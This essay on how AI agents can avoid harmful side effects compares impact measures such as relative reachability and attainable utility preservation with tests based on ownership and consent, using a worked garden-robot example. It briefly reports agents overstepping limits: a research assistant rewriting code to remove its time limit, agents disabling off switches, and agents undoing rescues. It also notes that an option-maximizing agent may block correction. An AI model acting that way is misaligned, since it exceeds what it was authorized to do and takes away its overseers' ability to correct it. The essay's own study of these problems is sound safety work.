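# Ownership and consent as tests for the side effects an AI agent must avoid

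## What a side effect is, and what could make one forbidden

An AI agent is a system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, such as steering a machine, sending emails or editing files. A side effect is anything it changes along the way that is not part of the goal. Most side effects are trivial, such as a robot wearing down its wheels or slightly warming the air. Others destroy things that people value, so designers need a rule for which side effects an agent must avoid. Machine learning researchers have mostly looked for that rule in impact measures, formulas that score how much an agent's action changes the world, regardless of who owns what it changes. A rival approach, based on ownership and consent, forbids the agent to use or damage what belongs to someone who has not agreed. Another borrows its notions of wrong and harm from tort law, the branch of private law under which people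 sue one another over injuries and intrusions.

### The box and the vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the problem its present form with the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room. A vase of water stands in the way. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such accident in advance. The robot gives no weight to anything its goal leaves out, so it can cause a major disruption for even a tiny gain on the task. The paper suggests that the designer should have written something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small simulated test worlds,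 includes one where such a constraint is left unstated. The agent has to get past a box without pushing it somewhere it can never be moved out of.

The side effects problem is related to the older frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised in 1969. The frame problem is how to describe an action to a computer without also listing everything the action leaves alone, while the side effects problem is how to determine what the action *ought* to leave alone.

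Amodei and colleagues preferred a general treatment of side effects to handling each case separately, because knocking over furniture is bad in almost any task, and because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random disturbance is more likely to hurt than to help. But they also called avoiding side effects a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, or harms to others, and saw no need to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. They never say who owns the vase, though ownership does come up elsewhere in the paper. An office cleaning robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside stray cellphones, since a phone probably belongs to someone. They use this example to show how hard it is to supervise a robot that can check with people only occasionally, not to explain what makes a side effect bad.

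Side effects of this sort have occurred in ordinary products. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives several examples. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal feces and smeared them around the house as it went on cleaning. Another, in South Korea, sucked in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. A self-driving car that obeys every traffic rule may still drive through a puddle at speed and soak people on the sidewalk. This can happen even if the designers gave the car the right goal, because its model of the world may contain nothing about splashing pedestrians.

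Saisubramanian and colleagues sort side effects by seven properties, including severity, reversibility and whether the agent can observe its effects. None of the seven covers who owns the thing affected or whether that person agreed. They also note that a user who learns of an unavoidable side effect may accept the system as it is. That seems right for the vacuum cleaner, whose user lives with the mess. It is less convincing for the car, which soaks a pedestrian and not its user. The passenger is the agent's principal, the person it acts for, while the pedestrian is a third party, and it is not obvious that a principal can accept a side effect for someone else.

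### States, actions and rewards

The formulas that researchers have proposed share a few terms, which *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) sets out in their usual form. A state is a full description of the environment at one moment: where the robot stands, where the box is, whether the vase is whole. In each state the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that fixes how the agent acts in every state. A discount factor between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards, so a quick success scores higher than a slow one. The value of a state is the largest discounted total reward the agent can expect to collect from there on, and training pushes the agent toward a policy that earns a high total. The noop is a special action that stands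 for doing nothing and has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

A small gain in reward is enough to make the robot break the vase. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 on delivering the box, the discount factor is 0.99, the straight path takes ten steps and the path around the vase takes twelve. The straight path is then worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, and the detour is worth 0.99¹², or about 0.886, so the robot breaks the vase for a gain of about 0.018. The robot may represent the vase's condition perfectly, since the vase is part of the state, but the reward has no term for it.

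A ban on all irreversible changes would protect the vase, but it would also prevent much useful work. Krakovna and colleagues compare the vase with eggs broken for an omelette. Both breakages are irreversible, but only the eggs have to be broken for the robot to do its task. They therefore subtract from the agent's reward a penalty that grows as the world departs from a baseline, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The designer sets the penalty high enough to outweigh the two steps saved by breaking the vase, but low enough that the omelette is still worth making.

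An agent will accept a penalty of this kind if the reward is large enough, whereas a constraint holds whatever the reward. In *Expected Utilitarianism*, Roff (2020) likens a reward-maximizing agent to an act utilitarian, who judges each act by the total good it produces, and argues that the old objections to utilitarianism come back as problems of AI safety. She suggests that engineers look at the constraints on action that philosophers have proposed in response to those objections. Property rights, as people ordinarily understand them, look more like constraints than penalties. For example, a guest may not smash the host's vase merely because the guest would gain more than the host would lose.

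### Ownership, access, authorization and consent

Ownership is usually understood as a bundle of rights, and the bundle varies from case to case. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004), in its revision of January 2026, lists what the standard bundle contains for tangible things:

- the liberty to use the thing, within the general rules of conduct;
- the right to exclusive possession, which puts everyone else under a duty not to trespass on it or take it;
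- the power to license others to do what would otherwise be a trespass;
- the power to transfer all of this to someone else.

Some theorists dislike the bundle metaphor and insist that property is a direct relation between a person and a thing. Those who keep it mostly treat the right to exclude as the most important stick, though a few put the owner's power to set the agenda for the thing first. The power to license is especially relevant to side effects. A dinner guest and an intruder may walk through the same door and sit in the same chair, differing only in that the owner invited the guest. A formula based only on physical changes to the house will score the two visits alike.

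The owner's right to decide generally holds even when the decision affects other people. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a woman who owns a steel factory may close it in her own interest, no matter how badly the closure hurts her workers and their town. Some resources have no private owner. Streets and parks are open to everyone under common rules, and the community decides collectively about things like military bases.

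What a software agent can do often differs from what the owner has allowed it to do. Access is what the software lets an agent do. Authorization is what someone entitled to decide has allowed it to do. A task's scope is the set of actions and side effects that a principal has authorized for it. Consent is an act by which a person makes permissible what would otherwise infringe that person's rights. Suppose an employee asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive by deleting her old videos. The agent has access to delete any file on the drive, but she has authorized it to delete only the videos. The drive also holds a colleague's private photographs. The employee cannot make it permissible to delete those, because the right to decide about them belongs to the colleague, who can make it permissible by consenting. If the colleague did consent, but the employee had told the agent to touch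 nothing except the videos, an agent that deleted the photographs would exceed its scope without infringing the colleague's right.

Agents' access to tools has grown so quickly that these distinctions now matter in practice. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools available to agents, attributes recent incidents to agents having tools for irreversible actions (sending emails, executing code and modifying databases). *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) describes an AI research assistant that tried to rewrite the code to remove its strict time limit. The limit was an instruction about how to work, but the agent treated it as a part of the environment that it could change. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists transactions and contracts that agents make without proper authorization among the risks that safety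 tests should cover.

### Harm and wrong

In everyday speech, people don't distinguish harms from wrongs. A harm is a loss to someone's interests, whether or not it infringes their rights. A wrong is an infringement of someone's rights, and it can occur even if they lose nothing.

Lawyers do not always separate harm from the violation of a right. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg observed that an earthquake can do enormous harm in the ordinary sense, but that in the usual legal sense people are harmed only when a human being, possibly themselves, invades their interests. His fuller analysis of harming also required the act to be faulty, to have no excuse or justification, and to violate the victim's right. *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (Perry 2003) drops those conditions. Perry argues that a person who sets back another's interests has harmed them, though fault and the violation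 of a right may decide whether that person deserves blame or owes damages. Consent does not generally undo the harm either. A boxer who agreed to a fight is still harmed if his nose is broken. This wider sense is more useful here, because if harm required the violation of a right by definition, we could not ask whether an act can harm someone without violating their rights.

Whether someone has suffered a loss also depends on what their situation is compared with, and Perry and Feinberg disagree about the right comparison. In a Wisconsin case of 1927, two separate fires merged and burned down a man's house, and either would have destroyed it alone. Perry compares the owner's situation with the day before, and concludes that whoever lit one of the fires harmed him. Under Feinberg's test, which compares it with what would have happened without that fire, there seems to be no harm, since the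 other fire would have destroyed the house anyway. Designers of impact measures face much the same choice when they pick a baseline.

Some acts seem to wrong a person without harming them. *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis* (Healey, 2017) discusses Arthur Ripstein's example of a stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out, using keys that do not damage the lock, and naps in your bed in clean pajamas and a hairnet. You lose nothing, yet most people would say that he wronged you. *Sovereignty and Consent* (2023) recounts how critics of the harm principle, the doctrine that the state may restrict people's liberty only to prevent harm to others, rely on trespasses like this one.

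One way to resist the example is to find an interest that the stranger did affect. David Owens proposes that people have an interest in the very fact that others wrong them by using their property without consent. Healey finds this empty, because the same method could credit a man with an interest in some stranger on another continent not singing nursery rhymes, and nobody would see how the singing made his life worse. Healey prefers an indirect link, in which people's interests in privacy and autonomy give them good reason to insist on a rule against using their beds. Whoever breaks the rule wrongs them, even when they lose nothing by it. If that is right, interests can explain why people have rights even if not every infringement is a loss.

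### The garden robot

An imagined case illustrates all of these distinctions. Ana owns a house with a garden, and she tells a garden robot to clear ground for a shed and take out the old apple tree. Ben owns the house next door and runs a small shop. The robot's work may have six effects.

1. *The apple tree.* The robot fells it, as Ana asked. The change is large and irreversible, and it is part of the goal, so strictly it is no side effect. Like the eggs in the omelette, it checks whether a test leaves the robot able to do its job.

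2. *The pear tree.* The robot also fells a pear tree that Ana owns and never mentioned. Physically this is nearly the same event as the felling of the apple tree, and no third party comes into it. The case is about scope: how far an instruction to clear ground reaches, and what an owner's silence means.

3. *Ben's lawn.* The robot crosses it on the way to the road and leaves no mark. Ben has not agreed and loses nothing, which makes this the garden version of the nap in a stranger's bed. An impact measure has almost nothing here to register.

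4. *Ben's flowerpot.* The robot breaks it. This is the vase of 2016 with an owner supplied. Something is destroyed, Ben is worse off and nobody asked him, so the case shows how each test deals with plain damage to another person's property.

5. *The pond.* Rain washes soil from the ground the robot has cleared into a pond that nobody owns, and the fish die. The robot never left Ana's land, and there is no owner whose consent it could have sought. The pond is a commons, a resource that many can use and no single owner controls, and it tests what a rule about ownership can say where ownership runs out.

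6. *The shop.* Ana turns the finished shed into a shop, and it lawfully takes Ben's customers. Ben may lose far more than the price of a flowerpot, but he never had a right to their business. The loss also reaches him through other people's free choices, Ana's and the customers', long after the robot has finished. It is the case for asking whether an agent must avoid a harm that wrongs no one.

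## Limit the agent's impact, whoever owns the thing

Impact measures are attractive mainly because nobody has to write down what people own or care about. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, want designers to be able to specify what an agent should do without also listing everything it should not. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain that the list of prohibitions is harder to write because a designer can usually foresee what matters to a robot's task, but the prohibitions would have to cover everything else that might happen around the robot. An impact measure is a coarse substitute for that list, and it relies on the point from Amodei and colleagues that people have mostly arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

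Small effects also leave time to correct mistakes. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, imagine a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers wrote the reward badly. They can correct the reward immediately, but the equipment stays broken. If the robot had kept its options open, they would have lost only a little time. Because an impact measure doesn't depend on ownership, it also covers an unowned pond as well as Ben's flowerpot.

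### Relative reachability

Relative reachability penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach than they would be under a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues start from the reachability of one state from another. Suppose the robot is in state x and needs N steps to get to state y. The reachability of y from x is

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

where γ is a discount factor, E stands for the expected value, and the maximum runs over every policy the robot could follow. If the robot can get to y in three steps and γ is 0.99, the reachability is 0.99³, or about 0.97. If it can never get there, the reachability is 0. Setting γ to 1 makes the number of steps irrelevant, and R becomes the probability that the robot can get to y at all.

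The simplest such penalty measures how hard it would be to return to the baseline. If s is the current state and s′ the baseline, the penalty is 1 − R(s; s′). But this penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the robot does anything irreversible, so a robot that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred. For example, in the box world from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the agent can push the box either to the right, where it remains movable, or down into a corner, where it stays for good. Even the push to the right is irreversible in the strict sense, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box and cannot restore the exact starting position. Both pushes therefore get a penalty of 1, and the agent takes the shorter route, which puts the box in the corner.

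Krakovna and colleagues fix this by averaging the loss of reachability over all states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here S is the set of all states, |S| is their number, and the sum runs over every state x in S. Each state that has become harder to reach adds to the penalty, and states that have become easier to reach do not reduce it. Pushing the box into the corner rules out every state in which the box is anywhere else, so the penalty for it is now larger than the penalty for pushing the box to the right. At each step the agent receives r − β·d, where r is the task reward and β is a weight the designer chooses.

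### Choosing a baseline

The obvious baseline for measuring an agent's impact is the state of the world when the agent started. This works well if only the agent changes anything. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, and the agent is penalized for a change it did not cause. It can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt, which stops the customer from eating it. The researchers call this interference.

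The inaction baseline removes the incentive to interfere by comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would eat the sushi if the agent did nothing, so the agent has no reason to touch it. But this baseline can lead the agent to undo its own good work. Suppose a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break. Lindner and colleagues attribute this offsetting to designers usually rewarding the completion of a task and forgetting to reward its consequences, even when the consequences were the reason for the task.

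Turner and his colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline in 2019. It compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized for the rescue once, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by reversing it later. On its own, though, a one-step comparison misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, the baseline already includes the broken vase. The remedy is to simulate two futures, one in which the agent acts and then does nothing, and another in which it does nothing from the start. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalized when it lets go.

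*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) points out that the stepwise baseline can discourage an agent from cleaning up after itself, even with simulated futures. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase inside if the door stays open. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. The plain inaction baseline does give the agent a reason to close the door. An agent should therefore offset its effects when this prevents damage from a step along the way, but not when it reverses the purpose of the task. Lindner and colleagues concluded in 2021 that no existing baseline could distinguish these two cases.

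Doing nothing is also a poor standard when inaction is dangerous. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues observe that an agent judged against that outcome would receive no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

### The garden under relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate their formula with a room with two vases. The same arithmetic works for the garden robot, which can destroy four fragile things: the apple tree, the pear tree, Ben's flowerpot and the fish. Each is either intact or gone for good, which gives 2⁴ = 16 states. Let γ be 1, so only permanent losses count, and let the baseline be a robot that does nothing.

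From the intact garden the robot can reach all 16 states, because it can destroy any combination of things. After it fells the apple tree, it can reach only the 8 states in which the apple tree is down. The other 8 drop from a reachability of 1 to 0, so the score is 8/16, or 0.5. The score would also be 0.5 if the robot had destroyed the pear tree, the flowerpot or the fish instead. Crossing Ben's lawn leaves all 16 states within reach, so the score is 0. With γ below 1, the score would be slightly higher because of the time it takes to walk back, but it would be the same for a walk across Ana's own grass.

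The formula gives Ana's request no weight, so the reward has to reflect it. Suppose the robot earns 1 for felling the apple tree and saves effort worth 0.02 by felling the pear tree too. The penalty for felling the apple tree is 0.5β, so the robot fells it if β is below 2. Felling the pear tree as well would cut the reachable states from 8 to 4, which adds (4/16)β, or 0.25β, to the penalty, so the robot spares it if β is above 0.08. Any β between 0.08 and 2 gives the result Ana presumably wants, without anyone having told the robot about pear trees.

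Relative reachability responds to magnitude, but each further loss adds less to the penalty. Each loss halves the number of reachable states, so four successive losses add 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. The penalty for Ben's flowerpot is therefore eight times as large if the robot breaks it first rather than last, though the pot is worth the same to Ben either way.

The measure has to simulate the future to count the fish, because they die only when the rain comes. If it rains ten steps after the digging and the simulation discounts each step by 0.99, the penalty for the fish alone is about 0.45 instead of 0.5. The 16 states do not include the shop. A designer could add Ben's trade to the description of the world, but the measure would then treat the loss of customers who chose to leave much like a broken pot.

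The description of the world affects the scores in other ways too. Suppose the designer distinguishes a cracked pot from a broken one. The garden then has 24 states, and breaking the pot outright leaves 8 of them, for a score of 16/24, or about 0.67. Felling the apple tree leaves 12 and still scores 0.5. Breaking the pot now scores higher than felling the tree because the designer described the pot in finer detail, though nobody has said that the pot matters more.

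### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve goals, rather than its ability to reach states. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function, and uses them only for this measurement.

The measurement uses Q-values. For an auxiliary goal i, the Q-value Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted total reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and from then on pursued goal i as well as possible. Turner and colleagues compare this with the Q-value of doing nothing, and add up the differences:

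Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, noop)|

The size of this sum depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, which are arbitrary. They therefore divide it by the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing:

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, noop)

The agent then maximizes R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s), where R is the task reward and the weight λ plays the same role as β. Loosely, λ reflects how wrong the designer thinks the task reward may be.

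Unlike relative reachability, AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, which discourages an agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that has been switched off can achieve nothing, so disabling the switch greatly increases what the agent can do compared with waiting for someone to press it. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

Suppose "harvest pears" is the garden robot's only auxiliary goal, worth 1 if the robot can still harvest pears and 0 if it can't. Felling the pear tree lowers the Q-value from 1 to 0, so the scaled penalty is 1, the maximum. Felling the apple tree, breaking Ben's flowerpot or killing the fish leaves the Q-value at 1, so the penalty is 0. If the goal were "grow flowers in the pot" instead, the penalty would be 1 for breaking the pot and 0 for felling the pear tree. A designer who picks the goals by hand is therefore, in effect, listing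 what matters.

Random goals avoid this. Each goal gives each of the 16 states a random reward between 0 and 1, and the robot is assumed to be patient enough that a goal is worth the reward of the best state it can still reach. The best of 16 rewards averages 16/17, and the best of 8 averages 8/9. Destroying any one thing leaves 8 reachable states, so it lowers the average by 8/153, which is 1/18 (about 0.056) of the original value. The table assumes that only one effect occurs, starting from an intact garden, and that the fish die at once.

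| Effect | Relative reachability | AUP, goal "harvest pears" | AUP, many random goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple tree felled | 0.5 | 0 | 0.056 |
| Pear tree felled | 0.5 | 1 | 0.056 |
| Ben's lawn crossed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben's flowerpot broken | 0.5 | 0 | 0.056 |
| Fish killed | 0.5 | 0 | 0.056 |
| Ben's customers lost | not in the model | not in the model | not in the model |

With random goals, AUP treats the four things alike, as relative reachability does. Its penalties are smaller, but this matters little because the designer can raise λ to match. AUP also contains a version of relative reachability as a special case. If the robot has one auxiliary goal for each of the 16 states, worth 1 if it can reach that state, the penalty for destroying any one thing is again 0.5.

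Lindner and colleagues doubt that an impact measure can work without some notion of value. They describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The system may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Raising the penalty eventually shuts the plant, and lowering it does not make the waste any safer. A penalty on change would also discourage a system from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a way to do so at no cost. Auxiliary goals could encode which changes are good, but the designer would have to specify those goals correctly, which was the original difficulty.

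### Gridworlds and SafeLife

Researchers first tested these penalties in gridworlds, toy environments of a few dozen squares. In a 2019 version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues combined the three baselines with several ways of measuring deviation. They scored the desired behavior 1 and the undesired behavior 0, and averaged each result over 20 runs. In the sushi world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 because it had no reason to touch the dish, while relative reachability with the starting-state baseline scored 0. In the vase world, the discounted form of relative reachability scored 0 with the inaction baseline and performed well with the stepwise one. In the box world, relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1 under every baseline, while the agent with no penalty scored 0.

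These results somewhat overstate how well the penalties work. For each world, the researchers tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that did best on a score reflecting the designer's true preferences. In practice, a designer has no such score. Turner and his co-authors suggested in 2019 starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the useful range may be narrow, so a single reduction could take the agent from doing nothing to doing damage.

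The 2019 AUP experiments used five gridworlds, each with one side effect the agent had to avoid: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task. If it caused the side effect, it lost 2 points on a score it could not observe. An ordinary agent failed the first three tests. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed the off-switch and vase tests. AUP passed all five, using 30 random auxiliary goals and a perfect model of the world to look ahead. A version without the model failed the off-switch test.

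Turner and colleagues credit this advantage mainly to the stepwise baseline and the penalty for gains, and they expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the same choices. More surprisingly, as few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to keep the agent from wedging the crate in the crate world, though none of them was related to what the designers wanted.

Relative reachability compares all pairs of states, which is impractical in anything much larger than a gridworld. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley wrote that both measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. Their harder test, SafeLife, turns Conway's Game of Life into a video game. Cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbors they have, and the agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns.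 It earns no points for green patterns, and the side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

For the 2020 SafeLife experiments, Turner and colleagues reduced the auxiliary goals to one. They let the agent explore at random, trained a neural network to compress each view of the board into a single number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. They then compared AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty on four tasks:

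- In an easy building task, AUP caused 27.8% as many side effects.
- In a removal task, it eliminated only about a quarter of them.
- In a building task with more green cells, it caused 63% as many and earned less reward.
- In a task where new cells appeared at random, it caused 39% as many and earned 111% of the reward.

A cruder penalty, which penalized every cell that differed from the start, caused fewer side effects than AUP in the removal and crowded building tasks, where the board changed little unless the agent changed it. When new cells kept appearing, the agent with the crude penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing. For unexplained reasons, AUP also did worse with four or eight auxiliary goals than with one, the reverse of the gridworld pattern, and its agent stopped moving altogether when λ was high enough.

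### Leaving room for future tasks

The future-task method is based more directly on the reason side effects matter, which is that someone may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. A robot that breaks a vase cannot later put flowers in it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore replace the penalty for side effects with an added reward for remaining able to complete a second, unknown task. This reward is the agent's expected success at reaching a future goal state, where all goal states are equally likely.

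The basic method again gives the agent an incentive to interfere, since a robot that might later need the sushi has a reason to keep it from the customer. The remedy is an imaginary second agent that does nothing during the first task and then attempts the same future task. The real agent gets the future reward only if both agents reach the goal. If the customer would have eaten the sushi had the robot done nothing, the imaginary agent can't fetch it later, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it.

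This approach also defines precisely when an agent has an incentive to interfere. It has one if some policy would earn more than the default policy of doing nothing when the auxiliary reward is the only reward. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the version with the imaginary agent creates no such incentive in deterministic worlds, where each action has only one possible outcome. In those worlds the method gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline, so the garden robot would again treat Ana's pear tree and Ben's flowerpot alike.

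They tested the method on the sushi, vase and box worlds and on two versions of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, one with two boxes and one with three. An agent with no auxiliary reward wedged every box in the puzzles, and so did an agent rewarded for being able to return to its starting state. Collecting the coins in the puzzle was already irreversible, so the second agent lost its bonus whether or not it wedged the boxes. The exact future-task method caused no side effects and no interference in the worlds where it could run, but it ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle. A neural network that approximated it averaged 0.53 side effects per episode with two boxes and 1.04 with three.

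Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, asked what problem such an agent is solving. They suppose that a person knows the true goal and will reveal it later, with a fixed probability p at each step. Until then the agent does best by maximizing

R′(s) = (1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · V̄(s)

Here R̄(s) is the average reward of state s over all the goals the person might have, and V̄(s) is the average of the best total reward the agent could still achieve from s once it knew the goal. The more likely the agent is to be corrected early, the more weight it should give to keeping its options open. AUP has roughly this form, so the theorem provides a rationale for AUP that the earlier experiments did not.

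### Language-model agents

Most work on the side effects of language-model agents has taken a different approach. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied these effects when evaluating agents. ToolEmu, for example, replaces real tools with a language model that imitates them, so that an agent can make a dangerous mistake without consequences. Other systems, such as POLAR, intervene while the agent is running. POLAR blocks tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets tool providers label their tools as read-only or destructive, but the labels are only advisory.

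Irreversibility is still the main concern here, but a person has to label each tool. These labels are a modest version of the list that impact measures were meant to replace. Designers understandably settled for them, because an inbox or a code repository has too many states to compare in pairs, and an agent rarely has a reliable simulation of what would happen if it did nothing.

The formulas are now used mainly as parts of other methods. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses a penalty based on the stepwise inaction baseline for an agent that has no language model. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) borrow the form of the AUP penalty so that weaker overseers can restrain a stronger language-model agent.

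### Whose options does the penalty protect?

AUP measures what the robot can still do, which may not protect Ben. Balogh (2026) objects in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* that the futures AUP and the future-task method protect are "the agent's own options". The 2022 theorem doesn't resolve this objection, because the person who reveals the true goal in it is the designer, who in the garden example is Ana. If Ana doesn't care about Ben's flowerpot, preserving the agent's ability to serve her gives it no reason to spare the pot.

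The usual reply is that the agent's options tend to correlate with other people's. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Alexander Turner described the original idea as an agent that preserves its ability to do many different things without knowing the human goal it should eventually pursue. A broken vase is useless for every purpose that involves the vase, whoever has the purpose. Turner and colleagues take the success of five random goals as evidence for this correlation. They argue that if different goals had little in common, it would probably take an enormous number of random ones to find any that discouraged the side effect.

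The garden shows why so few random goals can be enough, even for a robot that doesn't know Ben exists. For any random goal, the best of the 16 states is equally likely to have Ben's flowerpot intact or broken, so breaking the pot interferes with half of all random goals. The chance that it interferes with none of five random goals is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

The argument works well for destruction, which deprives everybody of a thing, but it is much weaker for taking. Suppose the robot carries Ben's flowerpot, undamaged, into Ana's garage. It can carry the pot back, so it can still reach every state it could reach before. Relative reachability therefore gives no penalty, and AUP gives at most a small one for the walk, even though Ben has lost his flowerpot. AUP also penalizes gains, but that does not help here, because Q-values already count everything the robot could do, and it could always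 have taken the pot. The same problem arises if the robot changes the lock on Ben's gate and keeps the key.

The experiments do not test this case, because they measured wedged crates, broken vases and disturbed green cells, not how well another party could still pursue its own goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge a related danger in the 2022 paper: an agent that maximizes its own options may prevent people who share its environment from correcting it. A designer could try to protect Ben directly, with a penalty based on other people's interests, but would then have to find out who is affected and what they want. Impact measures were attractive because they seemed to make this work unnecessary.

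## The case for letting owners decide

A rule based on ownership forbids the garden robot to take Ben's flowerpot or change the lock on his gate, because Ben owns the pot and the gate and has not agreed. Impact measures barely register either action. The robot can apply the rule without knowing why Ben keeps the pot or how much he would miss it.

The argument for such a rule has four premises:

1. People have rights over their own bodies and over the things they own.
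2. Nobody may do to a person's body or things what those rights exclude, unless that person consents.
3. If the person does consent, the act becomes permissible, whatever the reasons for consenting.
4. An agent can learn where people's rights begin and end, and what they have permitted, without learning what they value.

If all four are true, an agent can avoid wronging people through its side effects by tracking boundaries and permissions, without needing a theory of everyone's values.

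### Claims, liberties and powers

Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist, complained in 1913 that lawyers used the word "right" for four different things. Each is a relation between two people, so when one person holds such a right, the other has a corresponding legal position. Ben's rights over his lawn include all four.

| Ben has a | which means that | and Ana has a |
|---|---|---|
| claim | Ana must keep her robot off the lawn | duty |
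| liberty (Hohfeld's "privilege") | Ben may walk on the lawn himself | "no-right" that he stay off |
| power | Ben can let the robot cross | liability to have her duty changed |
| immunity | Ana cannot cancel his claim by her own decision | disability |

The duty falls on Ana, or on whoever else answers for the robot, and her instructions cannot remove it. She can authorize the robot to do only what she is free to do herself, which includes felling her apple tree but not crossing Ben's lawn.

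A liberty to do something does not include a claim that others let you do it. In one of Hohfeld's examples, the owners of a shrimp salad tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but do not promise to let go of the dish. He would not wrong them by eating the salad, but he has no claim against them if they hold on to it. Ben is likewise at liberty to sell to anyone who will buy, but has no claim that his customers keep coming. Hohfeld criticized an English judge for inferring, from a man's liberty to deal with others, a general duty on everyone else not to interfere. Hohfeld wrote that whether people should have such a claim is a question of justice and policy. The first premise therefore depends on someone having already settled which claims people have.

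### Why not cross and pay?

The best-known defense of the second premise is in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, by the political philosopher Robert Nozick (1974). He pictures a person's rights as a line around an area in moral space, and writes that "voluntary consent opens the border for crossings". He was trying to show that a minimal state is compatible with natural rights. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that he failed at every step, but Nozick's account of borders is interesting even if Warren is right.

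Ana might propose a more convenient rule that lets her robot cross any border if she makes good the loss. Nozick, who takes this idea seriously, counts compensation as full if it leaves the victim no worse off than if the crossing had never happened. Suppose Ana would pay up to $100 to bring the robot over Ben's lawn, and Ben would accept anything from $20 upward. Full compensation is then $20, and Ana keeps the entire gain of $80. If she had to ask first, they would bargain over that gain. An outsider can't use a theory of the just price to work out where they would settle, so the best way to find out is to let them negotiate.

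Another of Nozick's reasons is fear. Someone who slips, breaks an arm and collects $2,000 may feel lucky, but someone told by a stranger that he may break their arm next month, and will pay $2,000 if he does, will spend the month afraid. The stranger could pay his victim extra for the fear, but nobody would compensate the people who were afraid and never attacked. This reason is much weaker for property. Nozick admits that he would not spend a month in dread if he knew that somebody might take his car and compensate him fully, and Ben's flowerpot is more like the car than the arm. For ordinary belongings, the argument has to rely on fair bargaining and on the more general complaint that letting people cross others' boundaries and pay afterwards uses those others as means and leaves their plans open to arbitrary interruption.

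Nozick argues in a footnote that a place to dump unwanted effects is also a resource with a market price. He therefore rejects the distinction between using other people's things, which would require asking first, and damaging them as a side effect, which would require only paying afterward. For example, if Ana's robot lets soil wash onto Ben's lawn, she is using his lawn as a dump.

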